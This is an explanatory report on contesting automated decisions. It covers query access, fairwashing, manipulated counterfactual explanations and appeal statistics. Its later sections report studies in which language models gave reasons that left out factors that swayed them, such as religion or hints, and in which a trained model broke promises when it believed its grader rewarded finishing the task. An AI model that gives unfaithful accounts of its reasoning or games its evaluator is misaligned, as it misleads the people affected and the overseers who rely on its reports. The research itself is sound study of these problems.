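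Stewart identified a lack of evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 disputes (75%), and a lack of any explanation in about 7%. These figures cover only disputes that became public, and people who never learn why they were refused are less likely to start a dispute.

### A right to query the model

Both Stewart and Huang and Grote propose query access, a right to submit altered inputs to the model and see the resulting decisions. Unlike with a counterfactual explanation, the decision subject chooses what to change. Ana would need two queries. The model would still refuse her if she removed one missed payment, but it would approve her if she removed both. Once the creditor's records proved that the missed payments were not hers, she could use the queries to prove that the error had changed the decision.

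Huang and Grote would allow a limited number of queries and provide case workers to help people use them. Behm knew about his illness but might not have connected it to a personality test. A case worker who had seen similar rejections could have suggested testing that score. People who do not know what went wrong could test their most plausible suspicions first, or spread their queries over different kinds of features.

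Stewart's more detailed version would give a person 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access. They could then make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. Each query would return a score, a measure of its uncertainty and a percentile rank. The person could appeal if a change that should be irrelevant reversed the decision or moved their rank by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts would be enough near the threshold. The organization would then have to justify the difference. Stewart offers these numbers as starting points for regulators.

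In Stewart's example, an employer's software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Replacing two older technologies on her résumé with newer ones raises it to 0.69. The first result is a good reason to suspect age discrimination. The second is easier for the employer to defend, because the newer technologies are different skills that the job may require. Queries can show that a feature affects the score, but a reviewer still has to decide whether that effect is justified.

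### Cost, copying, gaming and privacy

Running a saved model on an altered file costs almost nothing, so most of the expense of query access would come from keeping old versions of models, helping people use them and hearing appeals. Stewart points out that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, at a cost of $5 to $10 each, and expects a similarly small share of people to use query access. Case workers would cost more, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is reasonable. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a decision-maker that cannot afford to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. This argument is persuasive for loans and jobs, where a mistake can cost the person far more than a review costs the firm.

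A linear model can be copied with very few queries, so copying is a more serious problem than Stewart allows. Ana could change her four features one at a time, by one unit each, and read each weight from the change in her score. Stewart argues that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system with 10 to 50 features, but 50 queries would be enough to copy a linear model with 50 features this way. The method would also work on logistic regression if the lender returned exact probabilities.

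A lender could make copying much harder by returning only "approve" or "refuse". Ana would still learn everything she needed, but Maria would miss any change that raised her score without taking it past the threshold. Regulators might therefore want to show scores only to a trusted representative. Applicants could also pool their queries, so Stewart suggests watching for groups that submit the same sequence of changes.

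Asking the system about her payment history would not help Ana game it. Letting her try any income, debt and job history would help her find the easiest way past the threshold, and Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to use what they learn this way. A regulator could limit queries to disputed facts and to features that should not matter, such as race. This would prevent most gaming, but it would also keep people from finding errors they had not suspected.

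Stewart notes that civil rights groups have tested landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without teaching people to cheat. The comparison is imperfect because the testers do not want the apartments. For fraud detection, where cheating is the main concern, Stewart would allow queries only through licensed representatives. Organizations could also cheat by treating test queries differently from real applications, so Stewart proposes unannounced audits as well.

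Privacy is the strongest reason to limit the number of queries. Enough answers can reveal information about the people in a model's training data, and the methods that protect those people's privacy work only if queries are limited. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake in the decision. A low limit would not hurt Ana, who knows what to look for and needs two queries, but it would hurt someone who suspects discrimination and does not know which of 1,023 combinations to test.

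## Can a decision-maker choose explanations that hide the real grounds?

Ana's lender could truthfully tell her any of three things:

- We would have approved you if you had earned $25,000 more.
- We would have approved you if you had owed nothing and had spent two more years in your job.
- We would have approved you if you had not missed any payments.

The first explanation might lead Ana to look for a better-paid job, and the second would keep her in her current one. Only the third would lead her to the mistake in her file. Unless she can query the model herself, she sees only the explanation the lender picks. If the lender also holds her $20,000 debt, it may prefer that she keep paying interest. If it wants to avoid disputes, it has a reason not to mention the missed payments.

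### Why there is room to choose

A decision-maker can have far more than three explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) counted the counterfactual explanations available to people in a German credit dataset with 20 features. With a common type of opaque model, each person had more than 100.

By choosing between two equally accurate models, a lender also chooses which explanations it can give people. For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

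Methods that score each feature's contribution, such as SHAP, leave just as much room. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, and the lender has to choose the group. For a weighted sum like the one Ana's lender uses, a feature's contribution is:

weight × (Ana's value − the group's average)

Applicants have 0.5 missed payments on average, so Ana's two missed payments contribute −6 × (2 − 0.5), or −9 points. If the lender instead compares her with people who have also missed two payments, her missed payments contribute −6 × (2 − 2), or zero. The main reason for her refusal disappears from the explanation, although the model and her file haven't changed. In an artificial example, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the credit from one feature to another just by changing the reference group.

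They also applied four methods to one person's file, using a single model trained on census data. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of the 12 features, while scores based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, but some explanations are still better than others. If the lender told Ana that her age had counted against her, it would be lying, because its model doesn't use age. But nobody could show that "earn more" was false, so a lender that wants to hide something can do so without lying.

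### What the decision-maker can gain

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the power to choose explanations comes from a well-meant effort to keep them short. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and the law and the technical literature give that job to the decision-maker.

One of their examples concerns interest rates. Suppose Ana's lender charges a high rate to people who score 10 and a low rate to people who score 16. The lender can tell her how to reach 10 without mentioning the low rate. She may conclude that the high rate is the only one available, and the lender earns more if she does.

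A decision-maker can hide the grounds of a decision without meaning to. Counterfactual searches favour features that are easy to change, so they can conceal that a decision depended largely on race. Barocas and colleagues add that the person may then believe the outcome was within their control. For example, the employer that rejected Kenji could tell him to get another year of experience and never mention that it would have hired him if he were white.

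*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that deliberately hides its real grounds for refusing a loan. The bank favours one demographic group for no good reason, but tells a refused applicant from another group that they would have got the loan with double the income. Decision-makers may also hide their grounds to avoid blame or to deter unwanted applicants.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's *Explanation Hacking* (2024) compares such choices to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. It argues that recourse is the wrong goal for explanations, and that they should help people understand the decision. Aiming for understanding would favour telling Ana about her missed payments even though she can't change them. But a decision-maker would still have discretion, because it would have to choose which facts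 give the best understanding.

American lenders have less freedom in their adverse action notices because Regulation B forbids them from leaving out a principal reason. The rule does not cover any advice they add about how to get approved next time.

### When the search itself misleads

So far the lender has picked from explanations that a search would find without interference. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can also interfere with the search.

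A search that works in small steps can get stuck and miss a much easier change, and the researchers trained neural networks to exploit this weakness. An auditor who ran the search on men's and women's files would find that both groups needed similarly large changes. If the owner first altered the men's files slightly, the same search would find far easier changes for them. With one man's age adjusted by half a year, the search found that he could get the loan by borrowing $15 less for one more month.

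They tested four search methods on German credit data and on data on crime in American communities. The small alteration made recourse between 1.8 and 20 times easier for the favoured group. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so poor performance would not have revealed the manipulation.

These demonstrations didn't show misconduct by a real lender, and they required the owner to know which search method the auditor would use. An exact method, such as Ustun and colleagues' integer program for linear models, doesn't have this weakness because it always finds the easiest allowed action.

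### Substitutes that look fair

A firm could also explain a model other than the one it uses. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied firms that respond to an audit by presenting a simple substitute for an opaque model. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

The researchers used short lists of if-then rules as substitutes. They searched for lists that usually gave the same decision as the original model but treated two groups more equally. They did this with census records on 32,561 people, where the concern was gender bias, and criminal records on 6,167 people in Florida, where it was racial bias. In both cases they found lists that matched the original closely and were considerably less unfair.

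Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The lender explains its decisions with a simpler set of rules, which would refuse ten of the approved men and approve ten more women, so that 50 of each are approved. The rules differ from the model in only 20 of 200 cases, so the lender can truthfully report that they match it 90% of the time, even though they hide a gap of 20 percentage points between the approval rates of men and women.

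A misleading explanation of a single decision is even easier to produce, because the substitute has to match the real model only for that person and look fair among people with similar files. In a follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that substitutes could also justify decisions about people who were not in the data used to build the substitutes, and that some worked for other opaque models. They concluded that fairwashing would be hard to detect in practice.

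A European lender that explained a decision with rules it hadn't used would now probably break the law, because the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet* that people can demand an explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data. But if the rules are plausible, the applicant has no easy way to tell that the lender used different ones.

### Measures of faithfulness can disagree

One response is to require explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model did, and to measure whether they are. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that the choice of measure can decide which explanation wins. They compared three:

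- Infidelity measures how badly the scores given to the features predict what happens to the model's output when the features change. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency measures how far the output falls if only the features named in the explanation are kept. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls if the named features are removed. Higher is better.

They then constructed a model with four features and three explanations of the same output, each highlighting two features.

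| Features highlighted | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best by one measure, and any two of the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. A firm could therefore choose its explanation and then cite the measure by which that explanation is best.

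The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. They depend partly on how features interact. Ana's model simply adds up points, so the two features that score best on sufficiency would always score best on comprehensiveness too.

Shanklin and colleagues do not think any single measure is the right one, because the measures test different claims about the model and the purpose of the explanation determines which claim matters. An auditor should therefore ask a firm to justify its choice of measure before looking at the result.

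### Choosing the reasons for a refusal letter

The same paper examines a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The bank later applied for a patent on it. It works in four steps:

1. Group related features into factors, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the refused applicant's, and average each factor's effect over every possible order.
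4. List the factors with the largest average effects.

Regulation B permits more than one method of choosing reasons, and it does not settle two of the choices this procedure requires.

The first choice is the reference, meaning the applicant or group with whom a rejected applicant is compared. The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval. One of the regulation's two example methods supports their view, but the other compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

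The other choice is how to treat factors that count against an applicant only in combination. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Effect under the procedure | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
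| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

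Ranking factors by the second column of numbers would not always work either. Suppose a lender adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and someone has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. A lender can therefore follow a reasonable procedure in good faith and still direct people away from an error.

### Fixing the method in advance

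Scientists discourage p-hacking by registering their analysis before they see the data, and a lender could likewise commit to one method of explanation in advance. Barocas and colleagues want decision-makers to at least disclose their method. A regulator can impose such a rule without access to the model, but someone has to run the method on the model to check that the lender complies.

The commitment would stop a lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the lender could still choose a method that always gives convenient explanations. For example, a fixed rule to mention only features that people can change would hide the missed payments from Ana and from everyone else with a mixed-up file.

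Announcing the method also helps an owner who wants to train a model to defeat it. Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from a randomly altered file partly counters this. In their test on the crime data, it cut the favoured group's hidden advantage to 1.2 times, though the model was about 75% accurate, compared with 81% for an ordinary model.

### Audits and simpler models

An outside auditor who can query the real model does not need a substitute. The auditor could submit all 200 files and would see the 60 approvals for men and 40 for women. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless once an auditor has this access, because the auditor can test the decisions directly.

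That argument is persuasive for an auditor looking for discrimination, but less so for an applicant. Ana could query the model many times without changing her payment history, and she would know to look there if an explanation mentioned it.

Full access to the source code and training data would let an auditor check that the lender had implemented its explanation method properly, but it would not show that the lender should have used another reasonable method.

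Bordt and colleagues expected inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this between opposing parties. If Ana's lender published its four weights and its threshold, she could find every counterfactual herself without submitting a query, but if it showed her only two of the weights, it would still choose what she learned.

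A simple model can still hide the real grounds for a decision, because the substitutes used for fairwashing were simple too. Someone still has to compare the published model with the lender's actual decisions, which takes more than Ana's own refusal. A simpler model may also be less accurate. When Slack and colleagues shrank their neural networks, the manipulation became much less effective, but accuracy on the crime data fell from about 80% to 72%.

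### Letting the applicant choose

A lender could offer several explanations to choose from, but it would still decide which ones to include. The five options that Ustun and colleagues' method would give Ana all leave out her payment history. Querying the model would let her choose the question herself, but she would need access to it.

The lender could instead ask about Ana's life and choose an explanation to suit her. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this. To respect her autonomy, the lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans, and she would lose some autonomy by giving up that privacy. They suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one that requires lawyers to act in their clients' best interests.

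Ana could benefit from such a duty without access to the model. But unlike a lawyer, who works for the client, the lender has just turned Ana down and may profit from what she does next. To prove a breach, she would have to show that the lender had a more helpful explanation and withheld it, so the duty would do little for her unless lenders had to record the explanations they rejected.

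## Can people act on reasons written by a language model?

Decision-makers increasingly use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to write the explanations that refused applicants receive. Sometimes the model only explains a decision that fixed rules have already made, and sometimes it reads the application and makes the decision itself. Anyone can check an explanation against fixed rules, but when the model makes the decision, it is often the only source for its own reasons.

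### A true reason that does not help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an invented family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar applicants with net assets over $100,000 and, separately, applicants who own a home suitable for them to live in. The family fails both tests. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This was true, and the model cited the correct regulation. But if the family gets its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

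The omission would also make it harder for a family to contest the refusal. If the agency had overstated the family's assets, the family could prove the error and still be refused because of the home on file. And if the home belonged to someone else with the same name, the explanation would give the family no reason to look for that mistake.

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would bring approval without the person changing their request. A ground for refusal is a set of facts that is enough for refusal, whatever the other facts are. If a ground contains none of the cited facts, it remains even after the person changes all of them, and the agency will refuse again. A recourse-valid explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every ground.

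Giving a person one reason for a refusal is enough only if all the other grounds depend on the same fact. In one of the systems that Arunkumar tested, which controls access to software projects, the grounds for refusal all involved the person's role, so a new role could remove them all. Under the housing rules, the grounds of assets and home ownership don't share a fact in this way. In Ana's scoring model, extra income can make up for debt, but under the housing rules nothing makes up for owning the home.

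### How often models cite enough facts

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that could check every combination of facts. Three sets covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to documents, code and computing resources. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several grounds, citing only one of them, even correctly, almost never gave recourse.

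The study used 420 refusals, half of them chosen because they had more than one ground. Twenty language models answered several versions of the prompt five times each, producing 141,750 explanations. The larger models explained only the refusals with more than one ground. Another language model identified the facts that each explanation cited, and the programs calculated whether changing those facts could lead to approval.

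Ordinary checks of correctness did not reliably show whether an explanation gave recourse. For refusals with several grounds, a check of whether the explanation cited a true reason would rank an explanation that gave recourse above one that did not 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Among explanations that fully covered at least one ground, 37% would have left the person refused.

Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when Arunkumar asked them whether the reasons were correct, rating 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When Arunkumar instead asked whether changing the cited facts would bring approval, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked the useful explanation higher 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, did so only 67% of the time, so an agency would have to test a model before relying on it as a judge.

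The five frontier models gave recourse in between 92% (GPT-6 Luna) and 99% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) of refusals with several grounds. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in between 23% and 70%. Letting models reason before answering raised the rates of four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%.

The results were worse when there were more grounds to cover:

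| Independent grounds | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

In cases with four or more grounds for refusal, six of the nine models in the last two columns fell below 80%. Getting approved in these cases required changing at least 4.5 facts on average. Arunkumar notes that an American lender that follows the Regulation B guidance and stops at four reasons can therefore leave out a ground that is enough to get the applicant refused again.

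These percentages do not show how often real applicants get useless letters. The programs simplify the rules, and the study counts every combination of facts equally, although some are far more common than others. The measure is also lenient, because an explanation gets credit if any change to the facts it cites would work, even a change it never suggests.

### What improved the explanations

Arunkumar tried asking three smaller models to say what the person should change, and it made almost no difference. Asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal worked much better, raising the rate by between 14 and 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations became longer, and those from most of the small models included more facts unrelated to the refusal.

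The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which may not be a fair test of how models write to applicants. When Arunkumar asked 11 small models to write to the applicant at any length, they gave recourse more often, by an average of 14 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra length, because the three models also tested on writing to the applicant in two to four sentences barely improved.

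Combining reasoning with the request for every rule worked better than either alone. For the two models Arunkumar tested this way, the rate on refusals with four or more grounds rose from 62–79% with reasoning alone to 84–90% with both.

An agency that controls the rules can avoid most of the problem by having its own software calculate every ground and give the list to the language model. With this list, three smaller models gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, gave recourse in every public-housing case when it was given the rules, but in 15% when it was given only the application and the decision. An agency should therefore not ask a model to explain a system's decision without giving it the system's rules.

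An explanation that cites the right facts may still recommend the wrong change. Arunkumar ran the changes that explanations proposed through the rules exactly as written. When asked what the person should change, the three smaller models gave advice that worked only 17% to 21% of the time. Among 13 models writing to the applicant, the advice worked between 8% and 56% of the time.

Some applicants cannot qualify whatever they do. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several grounds depended on facts that the study treated as unchangeable, such as immigration status or a lifetime entry on a sex offender register. A helpful letter would include this, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models included it. These applicants can still contest the refusal if the recorded fact is wrong.

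### When the model decides from free text

Suppose Ana's lender stops using its points table and gives a language model her whole application, including a letter about why she needs the loan. Governments have already used language models in decisions like this. In May 2026 a judge ruled that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had acted unlawfully in terminating federal grants en masse. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that staff had described using ChatGPT and keywords to make the cuts. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) says that depositions and records obtained through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, detail the staff's role in cancelling humanities grants. Few people refused a loan could afford to get evidence through a lawsuit.

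Recourse methods for ordinary scoring models need a list of features, a measure of distance and a set of possible changes. A letter provides none of these. Adding the word "not" can reverse a letter's meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave every fact the same. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in both wording and meaning, because no single measure captures the similarity of two texts. It does not claim to find the smallest possible edit. The number of possible letters is also practically unlimited, so nobody can list every version Ana might write and prove that the model would refuse each one.

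Small changes in wording can also affect the result. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how risky requests were on a scale from 1 to 5. Replacing one risky passage with another of the same kind changed the score about 31% of the time, counting changes of a single point. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that a more formal tone raised approval rates in simulated loan decisions by 3.3 percentage points with Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 with Gemma 3 27B.

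The advice "Write more formally" might be accurate, and Ana could follow it in an afternoon, but this would be gaming, because a better-written letter does not make her more likely to repay. If she learned that the letter's tone had decided her case, she would have more reason to contest the refusal than to rewrite the letter.

A more specialized model may be more consistent. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested JEV, a model designed for decisions, on 572 English-language CVs. JEV predicted suitable candidates about as well as leading generative models, and its results varied less between runs. It still showed small demographic biases, particularly in response to names. Consistency makes a decision easier to test, but a consistent model can still repeat the same mistake.

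### Do models know what would change their decisions?

Ana could ask the model what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They avoided the problem of free text by using small tables of facts, such as a person's age and education, and turning each row into a sentence. They could then get each model's decision on every possible row and find the nearest row that would change the answer.

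When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far from the smallest change. For example, o3 was asked to change a house's description so that o3 itself would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. The equivalent advice for Ana would be to have a very high income and no debt, even if a much smaller change would be enough.

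When asked for the smallest change that would alter a decision, the models tended to change too little. In a test on predicting people's incomes, this request lowered the share of counterfactuals that worked from 97% to 36% on average. Ana could lose two years by following bad advice of this kind. Neither stronger models nor those that reasoned before answering did clearly better, although all seven models tested are now well behind the best available.

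In a study of free text, Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification would change. Each doubling of a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its main reasons first made its edits look more like what a person would choose, but those edits changed the model's answer less often. A reviewer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less accurate ones.

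Newer models also name the wrong factors. Pawar and colleagues asked models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to match clients with financial advisers and name the three facts that had mattered most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to see how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of responses, a fact the model had not named affected the recommendation more than at least one of the facts it had named. If the reasons in refusal letters were similarly unreliable, many applicants would check the wrong part of their file.

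There is evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a good explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They measure the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation reduces their errors by 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

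The observers in the 18-model study were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people predict a model's behavior too. They also made people more confident, which is a problem when the explanation is wrong. In the 18-model study, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, despite its stated preference.

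Ana can therefore use a model's account of its decision to choose what to investigate, but an average improvement in prediction doesn't show that the account of why she was refused is accurate.

### Factors that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender might keep this text as a record of why it refused someone, but the text can omit something that affected the decision.

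Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such omissions in simulated hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. For each factor, they made two versions of an application and checked whether the decision changed. They counted the factor as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

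In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one response the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as too high, and in the other it gave more weight to the applicant's creditworthiness. It did not give religion as a reason in either response. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for people from minority religions.

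When the study found that gender or race had affected decisions without being mentioned, the effect generally favoured women and minority applicants, but the researchers warn that their edits may have changed more than the intended factor. They also point out that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper. Grok mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models, but sometimes only to call them irrelevant, which the study still counted as a mention. Grok's better record on disclosure therefore does not show that its decisions were fairer.

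*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of hiring, found that adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 15% in interview rates between demographic groups. Searches by keyword and with a leading language model found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

An effect of this kind is hard for one applicant to prove. Ana could ask the lender to rerun her application without a sentence about her religion, but one changed result might be random variation, so she would need repeated runs of both versions. Even if the sentence made no difference to her result, it might affect enough other people to matter, and only a test on many applications would reveal that.

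Other studies give models a misleading hint and check whether they mention using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models mention such hints less than 20% of the time when they rely on them, though more often than models that don't reason. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed one of 12 open-weight models, and found that the reasoning and the answer shown to the user diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Someone contesting a decision should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the letter, but should not assume that the reasoning is complete.

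### Does training encourage misleading reasons?

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. The reward model is given the explanation but has no information about what caused the answer, so it may score a convincing explanation above a true one. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model. GPT-4o preferred responses that left out the influence of a hint over responses that disclosed it 63% of the time for a Gemini reasoning model and 71% of the time for a Qwen one.

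*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested how this preference affects explanations. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people such as a toolmaker, and told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. They then replaced the profession with a neutral word to see how much the profession had influenced the answers.

Choosing the response that a reward model scored highest out of 16 raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The gap between the original and neutral sentences grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, so the profession had more influence. The share of explanations that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The researchers also trained versions of the model on the reward models' preferences. In seven of eight comparisons, reliance on the forbidden information grew without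 a matching rise in disclosure.

The researchers reduced the problem of explanations that hide the real reason for an answer by telling the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. The reward model could then penalize those explanations. This method requires knowing in advance which information to remove, which is easy when it is a profession in a test sentence but much harder when it could be anything in Ana's letter.

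Training may also teach a model to work out what its evaluator wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught one copy of each version that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and another copy that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

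The experiment is indirect evidence about refusal letters because it measured the models' behavior, not how well they explained it. But it gives a reason for caution if a lender scores its model on how reasonable its letters sound. The model could learn to write reasons that please reviewers, regardless of what caused the refusal.

### What interpretability tools can add

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for a pattern of activity that represented expertise, then strengthened or weakened it while models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job. This changed how many applicants the models hired. The study also found that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions a model makes internally. Interpretability tools could therefore help an auditor find a bias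 that neither the decisions nor the written reasons reveal.

Tools that examine a model's internal workings cannot yet give Ana a reliable list of the reasons for her refusal. The résumé experiment shows that one internal pattern can influence hiring decisions, but not how much it contributed to any particular rejection. A bias inside the model may not have affected Ana's result. The tools also require access to the model's internal workings, which a lender that rents a model over the internet may not have. For now, Ana would get more direct evidence by asking the lender to remove the two missed payments from her file and run the application several times.

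## Do human review and appeals correct wrong decisions?

A large share of appeals succeed in reversing the decision, but most people never appeal. The most complete figures come from American health insurance and European online platforms. Both industries use automated systems, but neither set of figures separates automated decisions from those made by employees.

### Who appeals and what happens

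Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health program for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals at least partly and upheld about 2% on appeal, while the other 88.5% were not appealed.

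KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower success rate for appeals, 67% in 2025, but this is not comparable with the earlier figure because it covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers and weights them by enrolment.

Appeal success rates also depend on the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes figures that the health department's inspector general collected on care after a hospital stay. The last column is the share of refusals appealed multiplied by the share of appeals won.

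| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The first refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, so patients who win an appeal still get their treatment late.

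A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. The first request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later. Insurers also have a reason to give in, because any refusal they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's official quality rating.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and gets a reversal rate of 39.1%. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

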